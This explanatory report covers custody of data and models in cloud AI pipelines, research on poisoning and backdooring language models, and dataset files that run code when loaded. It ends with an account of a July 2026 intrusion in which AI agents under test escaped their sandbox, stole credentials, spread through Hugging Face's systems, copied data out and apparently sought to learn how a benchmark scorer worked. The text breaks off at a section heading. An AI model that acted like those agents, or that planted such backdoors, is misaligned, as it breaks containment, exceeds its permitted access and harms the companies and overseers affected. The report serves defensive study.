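# Dataset provenance, model integrity and inference logging in cloud AI pipelines

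## How a cloud AI pipeline works and where custody breaks

A cloud AI pipeline is the series of steps that turns collected data into a working AI system on rented computers. The pipeline handles datasets, algorithms, models, configurations and software frameworks, which *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine learning files, calls artifacts. Few organisations make all of these themselves. Most download models from public hubs such as Hugging Face, buy or scrape data, and run the result on another company's machines.

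Dataset provenance is the record of where data came from, who changed it and how it reached the training run. Chain of custody, a term from criminal evidence handling, is a checkable record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. Custody breaks wherever an item changes hands or form and nobody can later show what happened.

A hypothetical insurer downloads an open-weight model, one whose maker publishes the trained model for anyone to run. The insurer trains it further on a dataset of past claims bought from a data company. It then deploys the model as a claims assistant that reads a claim, looks up the policy wording and can pay the claimant.

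### The stages in order

The purchased claims arrive in a storage bucket, a named container for files in the cloud. The cloud provider runs the disks, the encryption and the login system, while the insurer decides which employees and programs may write to the bucket. But the seller and the seller's suppliers could change the data before it arrived. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with agencies in four countries, notes that third-party data may contain false material by accident or by design. The damage can spread from a model trained on that data to any later model that builds on it. The insurer's downloaded model poses the same risk, since its maker chose training data that the insurer has never seen.

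Engineers then process the data by removing duplicates, stripping out names, correcting labels and converting the files to the layout that the training software expects. Each pass writes new files to the insurer's storage, and anyone who can edit the cleaning script can change the data in a way that looks like ordinary work. Chuvakin (2025), of Google Cloud's security office, writes in *Same same but also different* that version control is less mature for datasets than for code, and that training often consists of ad hoc steps that no central configuration records. A harmful change is hard to spot because legitimate processing has already made the training file differ from the seller's file.

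Training adjusts a model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, specialised dataset, here the insurer's claims. This stage produces checkpoints (copies saved partway through), the final weights and some performance figures. On SageMaker, the training and hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the customer's code writes the final model files to a set directory and the platform copies them out, according to AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker AI Processes Training Output*. The platform copies these files even if someone has tampered with them.

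The training job also needs permissions, which can be broad. A ready-made policy that AWS introduced in June 2026 lets a SageMaker job read and write files in storage buckets across the customer's account. It also lets the job create entries in the model registry, write experiment records and logs, and invoke functions and AI agents. An intruder who took over such a job could alter data, publish a model and add misleading log entries, although the policy doesn't grant permission to delete log entries.

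Training is also the stage where the link between data and model is weakest. Weights contain no readable list of the examples that shaped them. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods lack an efficient way to cryptographically link signed statements about training data to the resulting model. The insurer may have a complete record for its dataset and another for its model, with only a log entry or an engineer's assurance to connect them.

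The finished model then goes into a model registry, a catalogue of the versions that engineers may put into service. The registry may hold only an entry that refers to a file in separate storage, which can have its own permissions. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes how IBM's X-Force Red, a team that attacks clients' systems to test them, exploited this separation on SageMaker. The team replaced a registered model's file using credentials that could write to storage but only read the registry. A reviewer who looked only at the registry entry could miss the swap.

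At deployment, a server loads the whole model artifact, which includes the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), any adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and any bundled code. It also includes the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Engineers with deployment rights can change any of these, along with the standing instructions the application sends to the model. Records at this stage tend to be incomplete. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) observes that common provenance and experiment-tracking systems document datasets and models but leave out the text templates that govern behaviour at run time.

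Engineers also often quantize a model's weights, which means storing the numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded model repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. None included enough detail about how the publisher had made the file for an outsider to rebuild it exactly. The files may still be what their publishers claim. People mostly run these models on their own machines, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is in managed cloud services, but an insurer that deploys such a file would also lack the information needed to rebuild it.

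In the last stage, inference, the model runs on live requests. When a claim comes in, the application searches its retrieval store, an indexed collection of documents that here holds policy wordings and claims rules. It combines the passages it finds with the standing instructions and the claimant's text, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, a request to run an outside function such as a database query or a payment. After a tool call, the application runs the function and sends the result back to the model, repeating this until the model returns a final answer.

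Many more people can write to the system at this point. Staff and suppliers add documents to the retrieval store. Claimants, whom the insurer's security team does not know, write part of every prompt and may attach files. The customer controls the application, documents and tools, while the provider of a managed service controls the infrastructure that runs the model. The record of each exchange depends on which logs someone turned on, and the ordinary cloud audit log usually omits the text of prompts and responses.

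### Who answers for which part

Cloud companies and their customers split security work under what the industry calls a shared responsibility model. The split depends on the service, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) explains in its advice for small businesses. Microsoft gives a working rule for AI: responsibility generally lies with whoever performs the task. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group named the Coalition for Secure AI, works through several ways of buying AI. In condensed form, three of them look like this:

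| Part of the system | Finished AI application | Managed AI platform | Rented infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Provider | Provider supplies it; customer evaluates and chooses | Customer |
| Computing and model serving | Provider | Provider | Provider runs the hardware; customer runs the serving software |
| Application, prompts and tools | Provider builds; customer configures | Customer | Customer |
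| Data and the rules for its use | Customer sets rules; provider supplies encryption and identity systems | Customer sets rules; provider supplies encryption and identity systems | Customer |

The insurer could take either of the last two routes. Suppose it fine-tunes on Amazon Bedrock, a managed platform. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* assigns control of the application, the training data and the customised model to the customer, and control of the base model and its training data to the model's maker. Physical custody is split slightly differently, because Bedrock reads the training data from the insurer's bucket but stores the finished model in a bucket that AWS controls. On rented infrastructure, the insurer would hold both the training data and the finished model, and would have nobody else to ask if it lost track of them.

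Unclear lines of responsibility cause trouble when something goes wrong. In CoSAI's example, a customer-facing chatbot leaks personal data from a connected database after an attacker's message gets past its filters. The model's maker blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its tenant, and the application team blames the model's limits. CoSAI sensibly wants exactly one accountable party for each component, but its own matrix marks three of the customer's five layers on a managed platform as "shared". People who lose money will usually seek compensation from the company they dealt with. CoSAI cites a Canadian ruling that made an airline pay $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the bereavement policy.

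Whoever controls a part of the pipeline also holds the evidence about it. The insurer can inspect its own documents and settings at any time, but it depends on the records the provider keeps and is willing to share to learn what happened inside a managed platform.

### Digests, signatures and attestations

Three basic tools let people check a file as it moves between these parties. One is the digest, a short fingerprint of a file that in practice changes if any byte of the file changes. For a file containing only the five letters "hello", SHA-256, a standard method for computing digests, produces a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba. If the h is capitalised, the string begins 185f8db3. The digest doesn't show how large a change was, or whether it was accidental or malicious. The method works the same way on a model file of many gigabytes.

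Suppose a data company sells this file and publishes the digest on its website. An intruder who can replace the file on the site can probably replace the digest too. So the seller also signs the digest with a private key that only it holds. The buyer recomputes the digest from the download and uses the matching public key to check the signature against it. If the signature is valid, someone with the seller's private key signed the digest of exactly these bytes.

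An attestation adds a signed statement about the file, such as that the file with digest 2cf24dba… came out of version 3 of an export script, which the seller ran on its claims database on 4 May. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes several schemes that software makers already use for this. SLSA records how a builder produced an artifact and from what inputs, in-toto provides a framework for checkable claims about individual steps, and Sigstore supplies signed provenance with a public log. The paper warns against automatically treating any of them as proof that a system is safe.

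Establishing custody of a file means answering three separate questions: whether its bytes are the same, who produced it, and whether it is safe. A digest can help only with the first. Signatures and attestations help identify the producer, provided that the key has not leaked and the signer told the truth. Cryptography cannot establish that a file is safe, because safety depends on the file's contents and on what a model does after learning from them or loading them.

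The insurer's dataset shows how all the checks can pass on bad data. Suppose a dishonest employee at the data company changes a few hundred claim decisions before the company computes its digest and signs it. The insurer downloads precisely what the seller published, and the signature is genuine. Joint guidance from eight governments, published in March 2026 as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre among others, makes the same point: checksums, hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and miss any change made before publication. The problem applies equally to models. As Liu and Tsai put it, a cheating converter can sign its own backdoored file just as validly as an honest one. (A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present.)

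A check can also fail when nothing important has changed. For example, saving a dataset again with different line endings changes its digest. Liu and Tsai found that even honest conversions of the same model could produce different bytes on different computers. The insurer can conclude from a mismatch that it has a different file, but someone still has to find out why.

### One wrong approval, six possible causes

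The claims assistant approves a $9,200 claim for flood damage on a policy that excludes floods, and the payment tool sends the money. The insurer's staff find the error a week later, and at least six explanations fit the evidence they have.

The fine-tuning data may have been poisoned, so that the model learned to approve any claim containing a certain phrase. Someone may have altered the model artifact after training, by replacing the weights or adding an adapter. The retrieval store may have returned a corrupted copy of the policy that lacked the flood exclusion. The claimant's repair estimate may have contained an injected instruction, which is text supplied as data that the model treats as a command. An engineer may have changed the configuration, perhaps by editing the standing instructions or pointing the application at another model version. The model may also have made a mistake without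 any of these causes.

These possibilities cut across the usual categories. AWS, for instance, uses "data poisoning" for malicious content in a public training set, in a fine-tuning set or in a retrieval store, although the first two act through the weights and the last acts through the prompt. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) files poisoned training data under data incidents, backdoors under model incidents and injected instructions under deployment incidents. To the insurer, all of them look like one bad payment. What separates them is the trace that each would leave:

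| Possible cause | Custody records for files | Records of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Show a change made after the seller published its digest, but miss an earlier one | May contain the trigger phrase, with no clue to where the model learned it |
| Altered artifact | Show that the running file differs from the approved one | Show the wrong decision, but not the replaced file |
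| Corrupted retrieved document | Show nothing unless they also cover the retrieval store | Show the passage that the model received |
| Injected instruction | Show nothing wrong with the model or its training data | Show the instruction in the claimant's text or attachment |
| Changed configuration | Show the change if they cover prompts, templates and settings | Show its effect if they include the full prompt and the model version |
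| Ordinary model error | Show the expected files | Show sound inputs followed by a wrong answer |

The insurer needs the evidence in both columns. If it had perfect custody of its files but no record of the conversation, it could establish that the approved model was running, but not what input the model had received. A complete transcript without custody could show a clean prompt and a wrong answer, but the insurer couldn't tell an ordinary mistake from a replaced model. Ordinary error is especially hard to establish because doing so depends largely on ruling out the other five explanations.

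The staff also cannot identify the cause by resubmitting the claim. CoSAI notes that a model will not generally produce exactly the same output twice, even from the same input and standing instructions. A correct refusal on the second attempt would be consistent with every cause in the table, and by then someone may have repaired the document or rolled back the setting that caused the payment.

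## Checking where training data came from and whether it was altered

Of the six possible explanations for the insurer's flood payment, poisoned training data begins furthest from the insurer. Bad data with valid provenance records can reach a training run in four main ways. Someone may add it to the source before the first digest is computed, as the dishonest employee at the data company did. The content at a web address may change after a dataset's maker lists the address. A labelling or cleaning step may corrupt good records before the team computes a new digest of the result. Another model may have written the data and passed on a trait that no reader can see in it.

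### Web pages that change after someone lists them

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, to save storage and avoid copyright trouble, and each user downloads the pictures separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the pictures can change after the list is published, because anyone who buys an expired domain name can serve new pictures from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated the cost of doing this for ten popular datasets and found that $60 a year would often buy control of 0.01% of the images. They called it split-view poisoning, because the maker and the later user see different things at the same address.

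Altering a hundredth of a percent of a dataset's images is more than enough to make a model often mislabel a chosen picture. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, and trained an image model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted in 60% of cases. They also bought a few expired domains that each dataset linked to, served no pictures from them and logged the incoming requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

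The same team studied Wikipedia, which model makers usually read through periodic snapshots. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before the revert keeps the false text permanently. The snapshot process also visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time edits to be captured. Using only past edit records, the team estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles, before allowing for blocks and limits on editing. They suggested holding each snapshot for a day to include moderators' corrections, which would remove about 90% of the vandalism.

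Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had bought expired domains to poison training data. They searched two datasets and found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was using it to serve adverts.

Six of the datasets now come with SHA-256 digests of their images, and the most popular download tool has a digest check. The check discards replaced images, but it also discards many good ones, because merely resizing an image changes its digest. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million available images to keep out a few hostile ones. Looser fingerprints that tolerate resizing would keep more images, but an attacker can craft an image to match one. Some newer datasets also lack digests, and a later examination of three datasets from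 2023 found none.

More recently, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, argue that attackers can use public discussion areas to place text across the web without owning any sites. They also built HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how much of that text survives crawling and later filtering, a question earlier work had mostly ignored. Because the text is already on the page when a digest is first computed, checking the digest later won't reveal it.

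AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses how to feed falsehoods to AI companies' crawlers. Its main example is a DuckDuckGo search summary stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can draw on pages the search has just found, so this example is poor evidence that anyone has poisoned a model's training.

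### How few records an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure the risk of data poisoning by the percentage of training data an attacker would need to control. This made large models look fairly safe, because an attacker who needed 0.1% of a large training set would have to plant roughly 200 million words.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents in the training data matters more than their percentage. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the project. The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set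 at random positions. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some runs with larger or smaller amounts of clean text.

Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Success was measured by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 counted as visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

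A smaller experiment by the same team is closer to the insurer's situation because it involved fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. Adding clean examples to a dataset therefore offers little protection. Companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors. An attacker might infiltrate those contractors, although the team notes that few people have studied how feasible this is.

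The figure of 250 documents comes from the gibberish test. Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, and the team chose it because researchers can measure it before a model has learned to follow instructions. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also left open whether a more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions, would need more documents. In another test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

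In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which they had poisoned at most 0.1%. The poisoned text was meant to make the model download and run a script from the attacker's server when a trigger appeared. This backdoor survived later clean training that made each model an agent that types commands on a computer. The more effective trigger was any file path that contained a certain company's name. In the largest model, 92.7% of prompts with such a path produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string.

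With far fewer poisoned documents (2,500), the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts each and in a single training run. These short documents totaled about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents of the gibberish test. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but an amount of text that reliably breaks a raw model seems to produce only an occasional harmful command in a finished agent. That could still be enough for an attacker who gets many attempts. The attack also grew stronger with model size (13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% for the company-name trigger), and commercial models are far larger than any in the experiment.

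The danger extends beyond web text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints in the later stages of training can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal careful poisoning, though they will catch a badly corrupted dataset. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after initial training, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the decline in general quality grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. But they used larger shares than backdoor research does and did not measure backdoors.

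### Records that change during labelling and cleaning

An attacker with access to the pipeline can poison the training data without going through the web. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a design for tracking data and models with signed records, includes in its list of threats a service provider that poisons data while preparing it for a customer. The insurer faces the same risk from its own staff.

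Suppose the seller's file sometimes holds both an initial approval of a claim and a later refusal, issued after an assessor had read the policy. The insurer's cleaning script should keep the later decision, but someone edits the script so that it keeps the approval for flood claims. Every record in the cleaned file is a genuine record from the seller, but the model will learn that flood claims get paid. The seller's signature is valid for the original file and the insurer's digest is valid for the cleaned one, but neither covers the cleaning step, where the fault was introduced.

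Labelling is harder to check because nobody can rerun a person's judgement. If a contractor marks 250 excluded claims as payable, the file will still have the right format and mostly plausible contents. The insurer can record who labelled each claim and have a second person label some of them independently. If the disagreements cluster around one labeller, that person may have mislabelled claims deliberately or misunderstood the instructions.

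### Data that another model wrote

Companies often fill gaps in their data by asking a model to write examples. An insurer with few flood claims, for instance, might generate 10,000 more. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that this practice carries a hazard they named subliminal learning, in which a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait.

In the experiment, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves pandas, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers, then fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They train a control student on lists from a teacher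 that had no such instruction. When asked to name a favourite animal, the student of the teacher told it loves pandas names pandas more often than the control student does.

When the trait was a fondness for Donald Trump and the model was Qwen2.5-7B, the student mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell such a teacher's number lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A person reading the lists would presumably do no better.

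The effect varies between models, though. Van der Weijden and colleagues saw a weaker one in Gemma3-4B and almost none in Ministral8B, and for some animals the student's preference fell when it should have risen. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which leaves faint traces in everything it writes, and a student built from the same model learns the same shift from them. The traces have little effect on a different model. The effect also weakens when engineers retrain all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on set.

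Numbers are unusual training data, but ordinary prose can also carry traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models picked up animal preferences from faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, despite strict filtering. Only two of the five preferences transferred strongly.

Traits can pass between different models, so a company can't reliably protect itself by having a different model write its training data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Phantom Transfer*. They told Google's Gemma 3 to love the United Kingdom and to be brief, and had it answer the questions in Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. They deleted every answer that mentioned Britain, along with any that a second model, told exactly what to look for, rated as even slightly favourable to it. The remaining answers were like "59°", the response to a temperature conversion question.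 Models from other families, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still came to favour the United Kingdom after training on this data. The researchers also tested 11 defences that work on the data, including one that rewrote every answer, and none stopped the attack consistently.

Most of those training sets contained only poisoned answers, unlike a mostly clean file with a few bad rows. When clean answers were mixed in, the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned answers with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. So the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found for backdoors does not hold for all poisoning.

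The insurer can best protect itself by recording which model and version generated each synthetic claim, when, and with what instructions. If that model later proves untrustworthy, engineers can remove all the claims it generated without having to identify what is wrong with them.

### What a manual audit can find

Reading a random sample is the obvious check, and simple arithmetic shows how far it goes. If a dataset of N records contains K bad ones, a single random pick misses them with probability 1 − K/N. The chance that a sample of n records includes at least one bad record is therefore about

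1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ

If 250 of 10 million records are bad, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 22% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999975^10,000). If 250 of 100,000 records are bad, a sample of only 1,000 has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.9975^1,000), because the share of bad records is 100 times higher.

The reviewer must also recognise the record. The last column of this table assumes, purely for illustration, that a reviewer spots one bad record in five:

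| Records to sample from, with 250 bad | Sample size | Chance that the sample includes a bad record | Chance that the reviewer spots one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 22% | 5% |
| 10,000,000 | 119,000 | 95% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 92% | 39% |
| 20,000 from one supplier | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 92% |

A recognition rate of one in five may be too high. The most effective poison Hu and colleagues tested was plain prose that stated the false rule as fact, and one example read like a programmer's note about a routine repair. Documents that acted out the harmful exchange, which a filter might recognise by their layout, were far less effective (3.2% against 92.7% with the company-name trigger). In the insurer's file, a reviewer would have to read the policy behind a falsified approval to tell it from any other. For number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas,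 the recognition rate is close to zero, so inspecting more of them will not help.

Larger samples soon take a lot of time. At two minutes a record, 1,000 records take about 33 hours, and 119,000 take nearly 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work.

The last row of the table shows an improvement that takes less work. If all 250 bad records came from one contractor who supplied 20,000, a reviewer who samples 1,000 of that contractor's records will almost certainly draw several bad ones. The reviewer can do this only if each record is labeled with its supplier. The reviewer also needs a reason to look at that contractor, or enough time to sample every contractor's records.

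### Keeping a record of the data

Checking starts with a snapshot, a fixed copy of the data that nobody edits. For web data, the snapshot should contain the downloaded pages or images as well as their addresses. If size or copyright makes that impossible, the team can keep a digest of each file to recognise the same content later. It is safer to compute digests before loading the files into training software, because some datasets run code when loaded.

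Next the team writes a manifest, a list of every file in the snapshot with its source, supplier, arrival time and digest. Chuvakin notes that teams must decide how much detail to capture, from dataset names down to individual data points. Whole-file entries take little effort, but the sampling arithmetic is a reason to label every record with its source. The label would be the address and download time for a web page, and the labeller for a human judgement.

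The team then computes a digest of the manifest and signs that digest. This one signature covers the whole snapshot, because a changed file no longer matches its manifest entry, and changing the entry changes the manifest's digest. The signed manifest should be stored where the people and programs with write access to the data can't reach it, so that an intruder can't alter both.

Every later step gets an entry in a log. For the insurer's claims, it might look like this:

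| Step | Code version | Records in | Records out | Records set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import the seller's file | import 1.4 | 112,000 | 112,000 | 0 |
| Remove duplicate claims | dedupe 2.1 | 112,000 | 104,600 | 7,400 |
| Drop claims with no decision | filter 1.0 | 104,600 | 100,000 | 4,600 |
| Strip out names | redact 3.2 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

Each entry also holds the digests of the data before and after the step. The digest after one step should equal the digest before the next, and a mismatch means someone changed the data in between. An auditor can also rerun the recorded version of the script on the recorded input and compare the results, which would expose a file edited by hand after the script finished. For this to work, the script must give the same output every time, so any step that shuffles records needs a fixed random seed, and any step that calls another model needs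 a stored copy of the model's outputs.

Rerunning the altered duplicate-removal script would not expose the change, because it would produce the same bad result. The log identifies the script as version 2.1, so a reviewer can compare it with the previous version. The 7,400 rejected records are even more useful. If nearly all the flood claims among them are refusals, someone needs to explain why. Teams tend to delete rejected records to save space, which destroys the best evidence of what a filter did. These records need restricted access and a deletion date because they may contain personal details that later steps would have removed.

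Finally, the training job writes the manifest's digest into the record of each model it produces. This entry links the model to its training data, since the weights contain no such link. The training system should write the entry automatically when it creates the model, in a form that shows any tampering, as Chuvakin advises for such metadata generally.

### Cards, bills of materials and signed lineage

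A buyer rarely sees the seller's internal records, but sellers and publishers can share some of this information in several forms, which differ in cost and in how much the buyer has to take on trust.

A dataset card describes what a dataset contains, how its makers collected it and what its known gaps are. A person can write one in a few hours, and it is often the only place to learn what the data is for. But the publisher chooses what to include, and unless the card has a digest of the files, nothing ties it to a particular version of them.

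A data bill of materials is a component list that software can search. The idea began in manufacturing and later spread to software. It lets a company find every product that contains a given source. However, the list does not reveal sources that the seller left out, and Spoczynski and colleagues expect some producers to misstate what they used.

Signed lineage is a chain of attestations, each linking the digests of a step's inputs to the digest of its output. A buyer can check the chain without having the data. *Atlas* also runs the steps inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can produce signed evidence of which software it is running. This makes it harder for the computer's operator to lie about the process. The design still assumes that the service storing the records and the people checking them are honest.

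| Record | Main costs | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset card | A few hours of writing, plus updates | That the description is true, or that it fits these files |
| Data bill of materials | Software to generate it and staff to keep it current | That the list is complete |
| Signed lineage | Changes to every step, management of signing keys, sometimes special hardware | That the original data was true, or that an approved step did something sensible |

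The hardware may be less of a burden than it sounds. Spoczynski and colleagues cite earlier work that fine-tuned language models inside such environments with a slowdown of less than 10%. Getting every script and supplier to produce signed statements is likely to take more effort.

Many companies already have a version-control system for data, such as LakeFS, or an experiment tracker that logs training runs. These work well inside one organisation, but an outside buyer generally can't verify their contents, because LakeFS isn't built for checks by later users of the data and trackers typically don't authenticate what they record. A company of the insurer's size could reasonably start with its own manifests and step log, and ask the seller for a signed statement of how it produced the export. Special hardware makes sense mainly when someone else prepares the data and the insurer has reason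 to doubt them.

### Tracing a bad dataset forward

In June the data company tells the insurer that an employee falsified claim decisions in one of its exports. The insurer searches its manifests for the digest of that export and finds it in two snapshots. The model records show that three models, including the claims assistant, were trained on those snapshots.

The search then has to cover anything derived from the three models. Engineers may have fine-tuned one of them further to make a fourth. Another may have generated synthetic claims that were then used to train a fraud detector. A search for the falsified export's digest alone would miss the fraud detector, which was never trained on the export itself. Such chains are worth tracing for several generations, because *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that when each model learned from the output of the one before, a hidden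 trait that reached the first student faded only slowly. CoSAI recommends that companies inventory their datasets and models before any incident, since these links are much harder to reconstruct afterwards.

Training the affected models further on good data would not reliably fix them. Clean training weakened the language-switching backdoor only gradually, and the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived three stages of it. CoSAI instead advises recreating or retraining the model from a trusted baseline, which here means the downloaded model before any fine-tuning by the insurer. Engineers can use the manifest and the step log to drop the falsified export, rerun the cleaning scripts and train on the result. Without those records, the insurer would have to suspect every model it had trained since its first purchase from that seller.

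## Loading untrusted datasets safely

Digests and signatures cover a dataset as a stored file. A program has to open that file before anyone can train on it, and an attacker who wrote the file may be able to take over the computer when the program opens it. This attack doesn't require falsifying any records, and it can happen before a reviewer has read any of the data.

### How opening a dataset can run code

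A dataset in CSV, a plain text format with commas between the columns, holds only values. But some publishers supply their datasets with a custom loader, a script that unpacks data with an unusual layout. The buyer's software downloads this script and runs it with the same permissions as the person or service that requested the data.

A configuration file can have the same effect. It usually lists the parts of a dataset and where to find them. Some software also lets the file contain templates, which are pieces of text with small expressions inside, so that one line can generate a hundred numbered file names. If the software evaluates these expressions without restriction, whoever wrote the file can also use them to run commands.

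Some formats also let one file refer to data in another. HDF5, a format for large numerical arrays, does this through a feature called external storage, which is useful when the data is too big for a single file. On a server, though, an attacker could point the reference to any file that the loading program can read, including one that holds passwords. The program would then return the passwords as rows of data, without running any of the attacker's code.

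techscoop, in *Hugging Face AI-Agent Breach*, compares the problem to macros in office documents. A file's extension doesn't settle whether it is safe, because the danger lies in what the surrounding software will do with the contents. A valid signature is no guarantee either.

### What a processing worker can reach

Companies that handle many datasets usually open them on workers, which are computers or containers (isolated software environments) that process one job after another. A worker needs permission to fetch the incoming file, store the result and report to other services. Engineers often supply the credentials as environment variables, which are settings that any program on the worker can read. Code from a malicious dataset runs with the worker's identity, so its actions can look like the worker's normal activity.

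The worker may also write the lineage records that later stages rely on. While the insurer's import script ran, code hidden in the seller's file could change 250 decisions, compute a correct digest of the altered output and write a normal-looking entry in the step log. Every later digest comparison would then pass. Protected hardware like that used by Atlas wouldn't solve this by itself, because the approved import script would still be running.

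### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the public hub for models and datasets, automatically processes files from strangers so that visitors can preview and search them. In July 2026, intruders used this service to get into the company's internal systems. Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July and a much longer one, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

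The intruders were AI agents running on OpenAI models. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents escaped from the isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied software packages. An internal research model carried out most of what followed and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without a person directing the individual steps.

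Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) read the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted about 700 agents in the attack and concluded that its main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, which it sorted into about 6,280 clusters of related actions. The first was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The daily counts come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's summary of the second report:

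| Day in July 2026 | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Escape from the test environment and setting up a channel for commands |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Spread through Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Use of stolen credentials, access to source code |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, clean-up |

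The agents got in by uploading datasets. One dataset made a worker return the contents of its local files, including credentials and the worker's source code. Another used a template in a configuration file to run commands on the worker. The first report described both routes as code execution, but the second report showed that the file disclosure didn't involve running any code.

The agents used the workers to obtain credentials for the machines running them, then moved into several internal clusters, groups of machines that run the company's services together. Their access grew most on Saturday evening when, according to noze, they found a shared credential that mistakenly had administrator rights on several clusters. By the end, they had run code on 41 dataset workers, by OpenAI's count, and downloaded four private code repositories.

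Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents reached was in five datasets connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. It said other customer-facing models, datasets, packages and Spaces (small applications that users host on the site) were unaffected. The agents also read records of search queries on the dataset server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

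### Where the evidence came from

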